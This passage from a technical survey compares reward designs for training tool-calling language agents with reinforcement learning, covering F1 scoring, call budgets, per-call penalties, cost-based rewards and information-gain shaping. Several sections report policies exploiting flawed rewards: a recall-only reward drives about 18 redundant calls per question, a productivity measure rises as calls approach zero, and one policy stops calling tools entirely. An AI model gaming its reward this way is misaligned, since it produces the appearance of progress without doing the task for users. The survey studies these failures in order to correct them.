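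Feng and colleagues also compared the two published methods, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and averaging five runs for each. ToolRL scored 56.96% on BFCL and Tool-N1 scored 53.91%. ToolRL led on synthetic single-turn calls (85.21% against 77.50%) and on multi-turn tasks (13.25% against 10.00%). Both scored 73.39% on requests from real users, where all-or-nothing scoring had shown its largest advantage in Tool-N1's own ablation. The methods differ in training recipe as well as reward, but the results favour scoring arguments individually, even for a 7B model.

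### Why extra calls must lower the score

ToolRL's name overlap falls when the policy calls a tool that isn't in the reference. Extra calls don't lower a reward based only on recall, which is the share of reference calls that the policy made. *One Policy Is Enough* (Dariani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested such a reward on chemistry questions that need between two and six calls, for example to look up a compound's identifier and then its molecular weight. A reference call counted as made only if the policy called the same tool with matching arguments.

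They trained Qwen2.5-7B for 100 steps without a supervised stage. With the recall reward, the policy reached 98.25% recall on tool names by making 18.33 calls per question, while the references averaged 3.15. Only 19.70% of its calls were to the right tools, and about half repeated a tool it had already used. In 97% of episodes, it reached the limit on calls without giving an answer. Another call could raise recall but never lower it, and the reward didn't depend on the answer, so the policy gained nothing by stopping.

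F1, which combines precision and recall, corrects this. If the reference has three calls, a policy that makes 18 calls, including those three, has a recall of 1 but an F1 of 2 × 3 / (18 + 3) = 0.29. A policy that makes three calls and gets two right scores 0.67 on both measures, so recall favours the first policy and F1 favours the second. Dariani and colleagues trained three policies, each with a different F1 reward. All three averaged between 3.06 and 3.16 calls and always finished with an answer. The experiment covers one model and one domain, but random variation is unlikely to explain such a large contrast.

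How much an extra call should cost depends on what it does. An extra booking is expensive, but an extra look at part of an image is nearly harmless. Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, build this into a reward for zooming. Their method is called ToolsRL and is separate from ToolRL. They compare the crop with a reference box pixel by pixel:

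zoom reward = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + 0.1 × FP + FN),

where TP is the number of target pixels inside the crop, FP the number of other pixels inside it, and FN the number of target pixels left out. Suppose the target has 10,000 pixels. A crop that contains all of them and 30,000 others earns 0.87, although ordinary F1 would give it only 0.40. A crop that contains half of the target and nothing else earns 0.67 under both. Lowering the weight on extra pixels from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy on VisualProbe, a test of finding small details in large images, from 42.9% to 46.3%. The average number of tool calls rose from 2.13 to 3.20.

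### Five terms and a call budget

*Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar et al., 2026) trains agents on tasks that need several dependent tool calls. The agents call 343 working tools in 20 simulated services, such as banking, email and travel booking. The reward is a weighted sum of five terms.

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Whether each call names an existing tool, has the required parameters and runs, averaged over calls | 0.5 |
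| Coverage | Share of reference calls made with the right tool and parameter names, after any calls they depend on | 0.5 |
| Name | Share of the policy's calls that use a tool from the reference | 0.2 |
| Argument | Share of values that agree with the reference, averaged over the matched calls | 0.1 |
| Efficiency | Penalty for calls beyond a budget | 0.15 |

The budget B allows about half as many calls again as the n calls in the reference:

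B = n + ⌈0.5 × n⌉

efficiency = −0.5 × max(0, calls made − B) / B.

The brackets mean rounding up. A task with four reference calls has a budget of six. Nine calls give an efficiency score of −0.5 × 3/6 = −0.25, which lowers the total reward by only 0.0375 after weighting. Making one more of the four reference calls raises the total by at least 0.125, so the penalty alone wouldn't stop a policy from searching for matches by trial and error. The name term also discourages irrelevant calls, because each one lowers the share of calls that use a reference tool.

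This scheme penalizes a wrong argument even less than ToolRL does. If the booking for 13 May runs without error, it gets full marks for validity, coverage and name, and loses only a third of the argument term. Its total reward is 1.27, compared with 1.30 for the correct booking.

The researchers retrained Qwen3-4B several times, removing one term each time. They also tried a flat budget with no spare calls (B = n). The columns show scores on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, on τ²-bench and on T-Eval, which tests skills such as planning and choosing tools.

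| Reward | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 18.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 |
| All five terms | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| Without validity | 23.8 | 30.7 | 74.8 |
| Without coverage | 26.6 | 29.0 | 76.7 |
| Without name | 23.0 | 27.8 | 75.8 |
| Without argument | 30.6 | 24.5 | 77.6 |
| Without efficiency | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Flat budget | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

Abdelaziz and colleagues conclude that the name term and the spare calls in the budget matter most. On BFCL and τ²-bench, the flat budget scored worse than no efficiency term, which suggests that a tight budget discourages useful calls. Removing the argument term lowered the τ²-bench score by about four points but raised the BFCL score.

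Another experiment in the same paper makes these differences hard to interpret. When the researchers used a different language model to generate the training conversations, Qwen3-4B's BFCL score fell from 29.0 to 22.6. They call the results with the two sets of conversations "within noise". But this 6.4-point drop is about as large as the ablation's biggest effect, 6.6 points for the flat budget. If a change of this size is noise, the ablation can't establish which terms matter. The full reward did improve all four trained models' scores on all three benchmarks, but the BFCL gains ranged from 10.2 points for Qwen3-4B to 0.1 for Granite-4.1-8B.

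### Learning the tool before the task

In ToolsRL, Dong and colleagues reward only tool use and format for the first 200 steps, then only answers and format for the next 200. Besides the zoom reward, the first stage has rewards for turning an image upright and for drawing a line or point near the right position on a chart.

Half of the tool reward comes from the best image the policy produced at any step, so failed attempts are not penalised. The other half comes from the image the policy names in its answer, so it must also identify which attempt worked. On DocVQA-RF, a set of questions about documents that the researchers had rotated or flipped at random, the policy scored 77.3 when trained with both halves, 60.3 with only the first and 65.4 with only the second.

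Combining the tool and answer rewards in a single stage gave a score of 58.1, lower than the 62.6 from rewarding answers alone. Dong and colleagues report that models trained on both at once often fell back on reasoning in text. The two-stage result also depended on the data. When the first stage included images that were already upright, the policy often named the original image as its answer without correcting anything. In a separate ablation, leaving those images out raised the score from 67.1 to 79.4 and cut the average number of calls from 6.98 to 4.26.

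The drawing reward is another small test of partial credit. A reward that declined gradually with distance led to 39.1% accuracy on chart questions, while one that required a position within 10 pixels led to 37.9%. A near miss on a chart may still help the model read the right value, but a flight on the wrong day doesn't help the user.

### When more than one call would be right

All these rewards count only the reference call as fully correct, but a task often has several correct calls. If the flight tool accepts both "Boston" and the airport code "BOS", and the reference contains "Boston", ToolRL gives a call with "BOS" 2.8 points, the same as a call that books the wrong day. Tool-N1 gives both calls 0. Partial credit reduces the penalty for harmless differences, but it can't distinguish them from serious mistakes.

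Converting values to a standard form helps with some of these cases. Dariani and colleagues ignore capitalization and round numbers to six decimal places before comparing arguments. Exact comparison failed more often when they tried rewarding the model for repeating the tools' results in its final answer. Only 57% of the numbers matched exactly, although 92% were within 1% of the right value. The policy trained on this reward combined with a tool reward was the least stable of those with a precision term.

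Standardising values doesn't help when the policy uses a different valid sequence of calls. Abdelaziz and colleagues relax the order, as their coverage term only requires a call to follow the calls it depends on. The reference still determines which calls count, however. F1 can also penalise recovery from an error. If a policy misspells a parameter name, reads the error message and then makes all three reference calls correctly, it has made four calls and its F1 score is 0.86. Dariani and colleagues saw their policies correct failed calls in this way, although the reference sequences contain no such corrections.

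References can also go out of date. Some of the chemistry tools query live databases, and Dariani and colleagues removed 57 of 1,623 training questions because the tools no longer reproduced the results in the dataset.

ToolsRL's reward for turning images avoids the problem by checking only whether the image ends up upright. If a page is upside down, one half-turn, two quarter-turns, or one horizontal and one vertical flip all earn full reward. This state check can't replace reference calls for lookups, because lookups don't change any state.

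Models trained on reference calls can still do well when graded only on their answers. Qian and colleagues gave their models a search tool and tested them on Bamboogle, whose questions need several facts. Accuracy rose from 20.8% to 44.0% for the 1.5B model and from 52.0% to 60.0% for the 3B Qwen model, but only from 69.6% to 72.0% for the 7B model, a gain of three questions out of 125.

Better tool calls don't guarantee better answers. Dariani and colleagues trained three models with supervision and then with an F1 reward on their calls. The second stage raised the F1 score for tool choice on all three. The share of correct answers rose from 65.5% to 68.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 65.5% to 68.0% for Qwen3-4B, but fell from 69.5% to 64.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. The supervised examples ended with complete written answers, but the second stage scored only the calls, so it did not reward the models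 for continuing to report their results well.

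## Bonuses and penalties for the number and cost of tool calls

A reference sequence of calls also fixes how many calls a rollout should make. Most search and coding tasks have no such reference, and a reward for the final answer alone doesn't penalize calls, so training can add unnecessary ones. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (Li, Qian et al., 2026) tracked a 3B model trained with Search-R1's answer-only reward and found that its searches per question rose from about 1.5 to more than 2.5. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao et al., 2026) used a judge model to label the calls in 221 GAIA rollouts by Qwen3.5 models, before any training to reduce calls. According to the judge's labels, 68.0% of the calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer.

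### Four ways to score the number of calls

Designers can add bonuses or penalties for tool calls in several ways, and each depends on an assumption about how many calls a task needs. The table gives an example of each, with the reward for a correct answer that is worth 1 before any adjustment.

| Term | Example | Reward after 0, 2 and 4 calls | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for calling at all | +0.1 for one call or more | 1, 1.1, 1.1 | Every task needs a tool |
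| Charge per call | −0.1 for each call | 1, 0.8, 0.6 | Fewer calls are always better, and one price suits every task |
| Charge above a target | −0.1 for each call beyond two | 1, 1, 0.8 | Two calls are enough |
| Charge in money or seconds | −0.01 for each cent spent | Depends on the tools | The designer knows what a right answer is worth in cents |

A bonus for tool calls is useful for a policy that hasn't yet learned to make them, such as the Llama model that stopped retrieving when trained without R1-Searcher's search bonus. If the policy already calls tools, the same bonus distorts its choice of when to call them. Suppose the policy answers 70% of questions correctly from memory but only 65% after a search, because irrelevant passages mislead it. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.1 for searching, it earns an average of 0.75 when it searches and 0.70 when it answers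 from memory, so training favours searching even though it lowers accuracy. R1-Searcher limits this distortion by dropping the bonus after its first training stage.

A flat bonus at least gives no extra reward for calls after the first. The recall-only reward in the chemistry experiment could increase with every further match, and the policy made 18 calls per question.

Penalizing tool calls only above a target avoids discouraging calls that a task plausibly needs, but a rollout with no calls also receives no penalty. Only the answer reward then encourages the policy to call tools, and it does so weakly on questions where the policy rarely succeeds with or without a tool.

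### When a charge makes guessing pay

Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 20% of the time from memory and 50% of the time after four tool calls. A correct answer has a reward of 1, and each call has a penalty of 0.1. If the penalty applies to every rollout, the average reward is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 with four calls and 0.2 with none, so training pushes the policy to answer from memory, although calling more than doubles its accuracy. If the penalty applies only to correct rollouts, the average reward with four calls is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3, so training favors calling.

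This gate raises the price that the policy can bear, but it doesn't remove the limit. Let k calls at price c raise accuracy from p₀ to p₁. Calling then has the higher expected reward if

- kc < p₁ − p₀, when every rollout pays;
- kc < 1 − p₀/p₁, when only correct rollouts pay.

In the example, the limits are 0.075 and 0.15 per call. If four calls raised accuracy only from 0.4 to 0.5, the average reward would be 0.3 even under a gated charge of 0.1 per call, compared with 0.4 for guessing, so training would favor guessing. That is the right result if the designer would give up the extra correct answers to save the calls, but designers often pick 0.1 because it looks small.

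The two penalties differ more when every answer in a group is wrong. Suppose a group has four wrong rollouts, three with four tool calls each and one with none. If the penalty applies to every rollout, the rewards are −0.4, −0.4, −0.4 and 0, and the rollout with no calls gets an advantage of 1.73, however small the penalty per call. Groups like this are common early in training on hard tasks, so penalizing every rollout can teach the policy to stop calling tools before it has learned to use them. If the penalty applies only to correct rollouts, all four get a reward of 0 and the group produces no update.

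### Multiplying correctness by efficiency

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, build the gate into the reward by multiplication. Their method, Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization (OTC), scales the correctness reward by a factor that shrinks as calls increase, so a wrong answer earns nothing however few calls it took. In the PPO version, the factor for m calls is

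cos(mπ / (2m + c)),

where the constant c sets how gently the factor falls. With c = 4, it is 1 for no calls, 0.87 for one, 0.71 for two and 0.5 for four.

In the central example, four calls then earn an average reward of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, slightly more than the 0.2 for guessing. With c = 2, the factor for four calls is only 0.31, so the average reward is 0.15, which is less than for guessing. A large enough multiplicative penalty can therefore still train the model to stop making useful calls.

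The PPO version penalizes tool calls on the same scale for every question, while the GRPO version sets a target for each question. Wang and colleagues assume that each question has a minimum number of calls that a given model needs to answer it correctly. They estimate this minimum as the fewest calls among the correct rollouts in the group, and lower the estimate if the policy finds a correct solution with fewer calls in a later pass through the data. Correct rollouts that use more calls than the estimate earn less reward. A question that a large model can answer from memory may therefore have a target of zero for that model and two for a smaller one.

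They measure tool productivity, the number of correct answers divided by the number of tool calls over a test set. They report up to 68.3% fewer calls and up to 215.4% higher productivity, with comparable accuracy. The abstract of the NeurIPS version, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, adds that accuracy held up "especially for the larger models".

Productivity, here accuracy in per cent divided by average calls per problem, can rise while accuracy falls. *AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) reports results for a 1.5B model on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. ToRL, which does not penalize calls, got 23.3% right with 2.3 calls per problem. OTC got 20.0% right with 1.1, so it solved one problem fewer, but its productivity was 18.2 against ToRL's 10.1. The ratio also becomes very large as calls approach zero. Fang and Sun trained a 7B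 model that scored 92.8% on school mathematics with 0.02 calls per problem, while ordinary GRPO scored 91.0% with 0.83. Productivity was about 42 times as high, for a gain of 1.8 points in accuracy. The measure is useful only alongside accuracy, because a policy that almost never calls a tool can rank first on productivity.

### Targets that the policy sets for itself

Li and colleagues use the same estimate of the smallest sufficient number of calls in a method called ParetoPO. Their tool reward is

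exp(−α × |calls made − fewest calls in a successful rollout|).

With α = 0.5, a rollout that meets the target earns 1 and one with two extra calls earns 0.37.

A lucky guess can make the estimate too low. In the central example, suppose that four of eight rollouts answer from memory. Each has a 20% chance of being right, so there is a 59% chance that at least one succeeds and sets the target to zero. A rollout that makes four calls is then treated as making four too many, even though those calls raise accuracy from 0.2 to 0.5. Li and colleagues argue that the target is stable because it can only fall during training, but this also means that one lucky guess can set it to zero permanently. The absolute value in the formula penalises a rollout that makes too few calls, but only while the target is above zero.

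ParetoPO combines the answer and tool rewards in two stages. The first stage uses a weighted sum, scaled up or down according to how much recent rollouts have improved the best available trade-offs. The second stage ranks the rollouts in a group. One rollout dominates another if it is at least as good on both rewards and better on one. Rollouts that no other rollout dominates get rank 1, those dominated only by rank-1 rollouts get rank 2, and so on. A better rank always gives a higher advantage, and the weighted sum separates rollouts of equal rank.

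Consider four rollouts with a target of one call:

| Rollout | Answer reward | Tool reward | Rank | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, one call | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Right, three calls | 1 | 0.37 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Wrong, one call | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, three calls | 0 | 0.37 | 3 | 1 |

These advantages use weights of 0.6 for the answer and 0.4 for the tool reward, and the largest permitted adjustment within a rank. A wrong answer that met the target has the same rank as a right answer that took two extra calls. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the wrong answer would score higher. The published formula also makes every advantage positive, so the update reinforces wrong answers too, though less strongly, unless it recentres the advantages.

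The experiments compare ParetoPO with OTC and with two methods that do not penalize tool calls, ToRL for mathematics (MATH500) and Search-R1 for questions that need a search (Natural Questions and HotpotQA). Each cell shows exact-match accuracy (%), with the average number of tool calls in brackets.

| Test and model size | No charge | OTC | ParetoPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, 1.5B | 77.8 (2.1) | 74.0 (1.3) | 80.0 (0.9) |
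| MATH500, 7B | 82.2 (2.2) | 81.0 (1.5) | 84.6 (1.2) |
| Natural Questions, 3B | 40.4 (1.4) | 44.4 (1.0) | 48.0 (0.9) |
| Natural Questions, 7B | 39.9 (1.7) | 44.4 (1.0) | 50.1 (0.9) |
| HotpotQA, 3B | 31.2 (1.8) | 36.5 (1.4) | 42.2 (1.2) |
| HotpotQA, 7B | 34.1 (2.1) | 36.6 (1.0) | 45.2 (0.9) |

In mathematics, OTC made fewer calls but lost some accuracy. Over two model sizes and five benchmarks, it scored below ToRL nine times and tied once. On search questions it beat Search-R1 all four times, although the paper's text describes it as losing accuracy there as well. ParetoPO did better than both on every row of the table while making fewer calls. Li and colleagues suggest that redundant calls add noise and lengthen rollouts, so removing them can improve accuracy. The Search-R1 baseline calls for some caution, because its 3B model makes 1.4 searches per question in the table but more than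 2.5 late in the paper's training curve on the same dataset. The two figures probably come from different runs.

The simple part of the method seems to account for most of its performance. With fixed weights of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of the adaptive scaling, accuracy on MATH500 fell only from 80.0% to 79.1%, and without the ranking it fell to 77.0%. The number of calls stayed between 0.9 and 1.1 in every ablation. Changing the weights had a larger effect. With 0.2 for the answer and 0.8 for the tool reward, calls dropped to 0.6 and accuracy to 71.5%. *Act Wisely* (2026) found a similar limit when training an agent that works with images, with accuracy and tool efficiency optimised as separate objectives. Performance peaked at an efficiency weight of 0.15, and heavier weights discouraged calls that hard tasks needed.

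### A policy that stopped calling

Ye and colleagues reimplemented OTC and trained it on Qwen3.5 models of 4B, 9B and 27B parameters with four tools: web search, page retrieval, Python and a file reader. The 27B policy almost stopped calling tools, averaging 0.01 calls per rollout after step 300. In a longer run of 1,000 steps, it ended with no calls at all, and its success rate on the training tasks also fell. The 4B and 9B models didn't collapse, but size may not be the reason, since the 27B runs also used a higher learning rate. The only evidence of the collapse comes from this reimplementation, by researchers proposing a competing method. Still, the collapse shows that withholding reward from wrong answers isn't enough to keep a policy calling tools.

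The paper describes two ways such a collapse can happen. The reward can cause it by penalising tool calls but not missing evidence. GRPO's comparison within a group can also cause it, because once every rollout makes the same number of calls, the penalty is the same for all of them and no longer affects how they compare. If that number is zero, the answer reward can't restore calling either, because no rollout in the group makes a call that could lead to a rewarded answer. The paper separately criticises OTC's target for shifting with the policy's own rollouts.

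CARE-PO, their alternative, fixes the target before training. For each task, a judge model takes a successful rollout from an existing dataset and cuts it down to the essential steps. The number of steps becomes the task's budget, and the facts found along the way become an evidence checklist. A second prompt checks that the budget is achievable. The reward multiplies two factors. One is 1 for a right answer and a small partial credit for a wrong answer that found some of the evidence. The other is

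1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ × (1 − u)),

where the cost u is the number of calls divided by the budget, plus the share of the evidence that the rollout never found. Exact repeats of an earlier call count twice. The steepness γ (gamma) depends on a tag in the prompt that asks for low or high effort, so a user can choose between two levels of calling after training.

With a budget of four calls and γ = 1, a correct answer that uses all four calls and finds all the evidence earns 1. With eight calls it earns 0.62, and with two calls 1.23. A correct guess with no calls also earns 1, because missing all the evidence lowers the reward as much as using the whole budget. In the central example, four calls therefore earn at least 0.5 on average, and guessing earns 0.2. To keep tool calls in the comparison, each group also includes the original successful rollout from the dataset, whose advantage can be positive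 but never negative.

The table shows percentage success rates on GAIA, with the average number of tool calls in brackets. For OTC at 27B, Ye and colleagues used a checkpoint from before the collapse.

| Model | Untrained | OTC | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5 (8.27) | 28.1 (4.14) | 31.9 (5.01) | 31.9 (7.60) |
| 9B | 40.2 (8.26) | 40.6 (5.01) | 39.8 (3.42) | 43.8 (4.44) |
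| 27B | 51.3 (10.66) | 52.1 (5.57) | 57.4 (5.20) | 54.7 (6.12) |

CARE-PO's policies kept calling tools at all three model sizes. In the longer 27B run, calls levelled off at about three per rollout. The ablations don't show which part of the method prevents collapse, because they used the 9B model, where OTC didn't collapse either. Removing the evidence term from the cost hardly changed that model's success rate (39.6% against 39.8%) and raised its average number of calls from 3.42 to 4.00.

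Much of the reduction in calls came from rollouts that were failing anyway. The untrained 9B model reached the limit of 20 calls in 15.6% of its rollouts, and nearly all of those gave wrong answers. At low effort, only 1.4% of rollouts reached the limit, and this drop accounts for 58.5% of the total reduction in calls. However, a judge considered 21% of the removed calls necessary. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, where most questions need only two facts and few calls can be cut, the 9B model's success fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort.

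### Charging only for unnecessary calls

A charge should ideally fall on questions that the policy could have answered without the tool. Fang and Sun approximate this with the group's success rate. In AdaTIR, a rollout pays only if its answer is right and its question is easy, which they define as more than 20% of the group being right. This threshold is generous, and "easy" covers all but the hardest questions. The charge for N calls is

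λ × sin(πN / 8),

for a limit of four calls. The first call costs 0.38λ and the fourth only 0.08λ, so most of the pressure falls on the decision to call at all.

The paper also addresses correct rollouts that get a negative advantage because of the tool-call penalty. Suppose three of four rollouts are correct, one of those three made four calls, and λ is 0.5, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. GRPO gives the correct rollout with four calls an advantage of −0.30, and the update makes that correct solution less likely. AdaTIR computes separate advantages for correctness and efficiency and caps the efficiency part at slightly less than the correctness part, which gives the same rollout an advantage of about +0.06. When all the rollouts are correct, the correctness advantage is zero and the cap shrinks to a small constant, so an extra call can still make the advantage slightly negative.

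Compared with ordinary GRPO, AdaTIR raised the 7B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 33.8% to 37.1% and cut its tool calls from 2.02 to 1.45 per problem. On AMC23, another competition, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 72.3%. With tool calls blocked, the AdaTIR model beat the GRPO model by 4.8 points on AIME 2024. This suggests that it had learned to do some of the reasoning itself, not just to make fewer calls.

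A group's success rate is an indirect sign of whether a tool was necessary, since the policy may succeed on a question only because it used one. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, test this more directly. In each group of 16 rollouts, at least two run with tools switched off and a prompt that forbids them. Their method, EAPO, multiplies each rollout's reward by

d + (1 − d) × exp(−β × extra calls),

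where d is the share of wrong answers in the group and extra calls are those beyond the fewest in any correct rollout. Rollouts without tools pay nothing.

With β = 0.5, a correct rollout that makes two extra calls keeps 41% of its reward if 15 of the 16 answers are right, and 92% if only two are. The model can therefore experiment with tools on hard questions, where a lucky guess that lowers the target barely reduces the rewards of other correct rollouts. Oddly, the multiplication also shrinks the penalty for malformed rollouts that make extra calls. Their reward starts at −1, but two extra calls on the question with 15 right answers bring it to −0.41.

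On four sets of search questions, EAPO raised a 7B model's average F1 score from 46.8 under GRPO to 51.6 and cut calls from 2.87 to 2.08. On five sets of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 63.5%, but calls didn't fall (0.96 under GRPO and 0.99 under EAPO). Even on GSM8K, a set of school problems, the trained model called a tool 1.01 times per problem, although the untrained model solved 90.2% of them without tools. AdaTIR cut calls on GSM8K to 0.02 per problem.

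EAPO's policy evidently didn't learn when not to use the tool in arithmetic. One possible reason is that successes under prompts that forbid tools mainly train the policy to work without them when the prompt says so. Another is that the target, the fewest calls in a correct rollout, may count only rollouts that used a tool, in which case a single call is never penalized. The paper's wording is ambiguous on this point. The accuracy gains can't be attributed to the penalty alone, because EAPO also gives extra weight, in correct rollouts, to tokens the policy was unsure about.

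### Charging for time and money

Tool calls use different amounts of compute, which a simple count doesn't measure. In a long rollout, an early call uses more than a late one because its result stays in the transcript and the model processes it again on every later turn. When CARE-PO cut the 9B model's calls by 58.6%, the text the model had to process fell by 67%, from 104,400 tokens per question to 34,600. Compute per call can vary even more between tools, particularly when one of them is another language model.

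Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, train an 8B model to delegate work to tools that range from a web search to GPT-5. They record what each rollout cost in dollars, at commercial prices for the tokens it used, and how long it took. The scorer rescales each quantity within the group so that the cheapest rollout gets 1 and the dearest gets 0, and does the same for time. If the rollout solves the task, its reward is

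p_outcome × outcome + p_cost × cost score + p_time × time score + tool preferences.

Otherwise it earns 0. The weights p represent the user's preferences, which the training prompts describe in words. Prices vary between training tasks, so the policy has to read them and can't memorise which tool is cheap.

Suppose three rollouts solve a task for 5, 10 and 30 cents, and a fourth fails at a cost within that range. With weights of 1 for the outcome and 0.5 for cost, and the other terms left out, the rewards are 1.5, 1.4, 1 and 0. A success always earns more than a failure, regardless of cost. In the central example, guessing earns at most 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 on average and calling the tool earns at least 0.5, provided the group contains both successes and failures.

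Rescaling within the group discards how much each rollout actually cost. If every rollout costs between 5.0 and 5.1 cents, the most expensive one loses as much reward as a 30-cent rollout does in the example. The preference terms can also reward tool calls. If a user favours local search for privacy and gives it a positive weight, then among the rollouts that solve the task, the one that calls local search most often earns the most from that term, whether or not the extra searches were useful.

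Su and colleagues tested the trained model on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, on the factual questions of FRAMES, and on τ²-bench. Scores are percentages. Cost and time are averages per question over HLE and FRAMES. In the last two rows, the model had to delegate to language models that weren't among its tools in training.

| System | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-bench | Cost (US cents) | Time (minutes) |
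|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search, code and domain functions | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-8B delegating, before training | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 | 18.3 |
| The same model after training | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| Before training, unfamiliar models | 12.6 | 34.9 | 38.3 | 37.9 | 10.6 |
| After training, unfamiliar models | 22.0 | 73.8 | 48.8 | 34.8 | 8.2 |

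When the 8B model could call familiar models, training cut its cost by two thirds and its time by more than half, while all three scores rose. Before training, it had sent most of its work to GPT-5. The comparison covers the whole training programme, so it doesn't show how much of the saving came from the reward's cost and time terms. A policy rewarded only for right answers might also have dropped some wasteful calls. With unfamiliar models, the trained policy was still far more accurate than the untrained one, but it cost only 8% less.

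## Rewarding what a search brings back

A penalty per call lowers the reward equally for a search that finds the answer and one that finds nothing. To tell them apart, a scorer has to look at what each search returned, because the wording of a query is a poor guide to what it will return. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents*, compared a teacher model's assessment of a smaller model's queries with the value of the text that came back, and the two disagreed on 43.7% of searches.

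In an empirical study of search agents, Jin and colleagues tested a reward for retrieved text and concluded that such rewards are unnecessary. Later experiments report gains from similar rewards. They differ mainly in when the reward applies and which tokens receive it.

### Three signals for a single search

Answer match rewards a search if the returned text contains the reference answer. It needs no data beyond the question-answer pairs that the outcome reward already uses.

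Evidence match rewards a search if the text it retrieves matches passages marked in advance as support for the answer. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, built 14,000 training questions with these passages marked by combining facts from Wikidata and Wikipedia. Each question breaks down into subquestions with their own supporting passages. Coverage is the share of subquestions whose passages the agent has retrieved. A stricter version counts a subquestion only when the agent has also covered the ones it depends on.

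One of their questions asks which dynasty the father of Burma's king from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. In a recorded rollout, the first search returned a passage identifying the king as Naratheinkha and another describing Narathu as a king of the Pagan dynasty. Narathu was Naratheinkha's father, but the agent hadn't yet retrieved the passage showing this. Suppose a second search finds that passage.

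| Signal | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| Answer match | 1 | 0 |
| Coverage | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Coverage with prerequisites | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Each search earns reward only for progress beyond the previous best, so retrieving the same evidence again earns nothing. An answer-match reward goes entirely to the first search, although the agent couldn't yet know that Narathu was the right person.

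Information gain is the rise in the policy's own probability of the reference answer. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (IGPO) uses it as a reward for each search. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization*, calculate it by attaching the reference answer to the transcript and scoring its L tokens:

s = exp((log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L),

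where each p is the probability of one token given everything before it. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has s = 0.6. The gain from a search is s afterwards minus s before. If s starts at 0.05, rises to 0.30 after one search and slips to 0.28 after another, the gains are 0.25 and −0.02.

*Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses an "information gain reward" that measures the overlap between retrieved text and the reference answer. Despite its name, this reward is a form of answer match.

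### What the sum of the gains guarantees

The two gains add up to 0.23, which is the final value minus the starting value:

(0.30 − 0.05) + (0.28 − 0.30) = 0.28 − 0.05.

The intermediate value cancels, and the same happens with any number of searches. A policy therefore can't raise its total by spreading the same progress over more searches, or by losing progress and then regaining it.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a theorem about added rewards of this form. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number. For every step from state s to state s′, add

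γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward, where γ is the discount on later rewards. The best policy under the new rewards is then also the best under the original ones. This is called potential-based shaping, and Φ is the potential. With γ = 1, the transcript as the state and the probability of the reference answer as Φ, the added reward is the information gain.

Without discounting, the guarantee requires Φ to end every rollout at the same value, normally zero, and information-gain rewards usually break this condition. If the example met it, the last step would add 0 − 0.28 and bring the total to −0.05. Every rollout of that question would get the same total, because they all start at 0.05. But *A²TGPO* (2026) describes IGPO as giving the final turn only the outcome reward. A rollout whose searches end at 0.80 therefore gets 0.75 in gains, while one that ends at 0.28 gets 0.23, even if both answer wrongly.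 The designer may want this, but it can change which policy is best. If an agent would already answer correctly at 0.60, another search that takes it to 0.90 adds 0.30 to its reward without changing the answer.

The theorem also assumes a fixed potential, but the policy's probabilities change during training. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the gain with a frozen teacher model. However, they use the gain to adjust imitation of the teacher, not as a reward in reinforcement learning.

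Group normalisation creates a further difficulty. If the designer includes the closing step and adds all the gains to the rollout's total, every rollout gets the same −0.05, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's mean. The shaping keeps its guarantee but has no effect on training. To have an effect, each gain must stay attached to its own turn, but if the gains are normalised there, their sum no longer depends only on where the rollout starts and ends. Suppose the gains in a group have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.15. A rollout with gains of 0.25 and −0.02 gets 1.0 and −0.8 after normalisation, which add up to 0.2. A rollout that makes the same overall progress in a single search, from 0.05 to 0.28, gets 0.87.

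Clipping negative gains to zero also means that the rewards no longer add up to the overall change. A policy that moves from 0.05 to 0.30, down to 0.10 and back to 0.30 should receive 0.25 in total, but with clipping it receives 0.45. Rewarding only progress beyond the previous best, as Huang and colleagues do with their signals, would prevent this. GRPO's own clipping does not change the gains. However, the theorem applies to the best policy, not the policy that a limited number of clipped updates will reach, so a shaping reward can still change the result of training.

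### The argument that retrieval rewards are unnecessary

Jin and colleagues used answer match as their signal. Only wrong answers could earn the bonus of 0.1, which was added to the format reward they already received (0.2 with the 3B model and 0.4 with the 7B model). The table shows exact match averaged over seven datasets.

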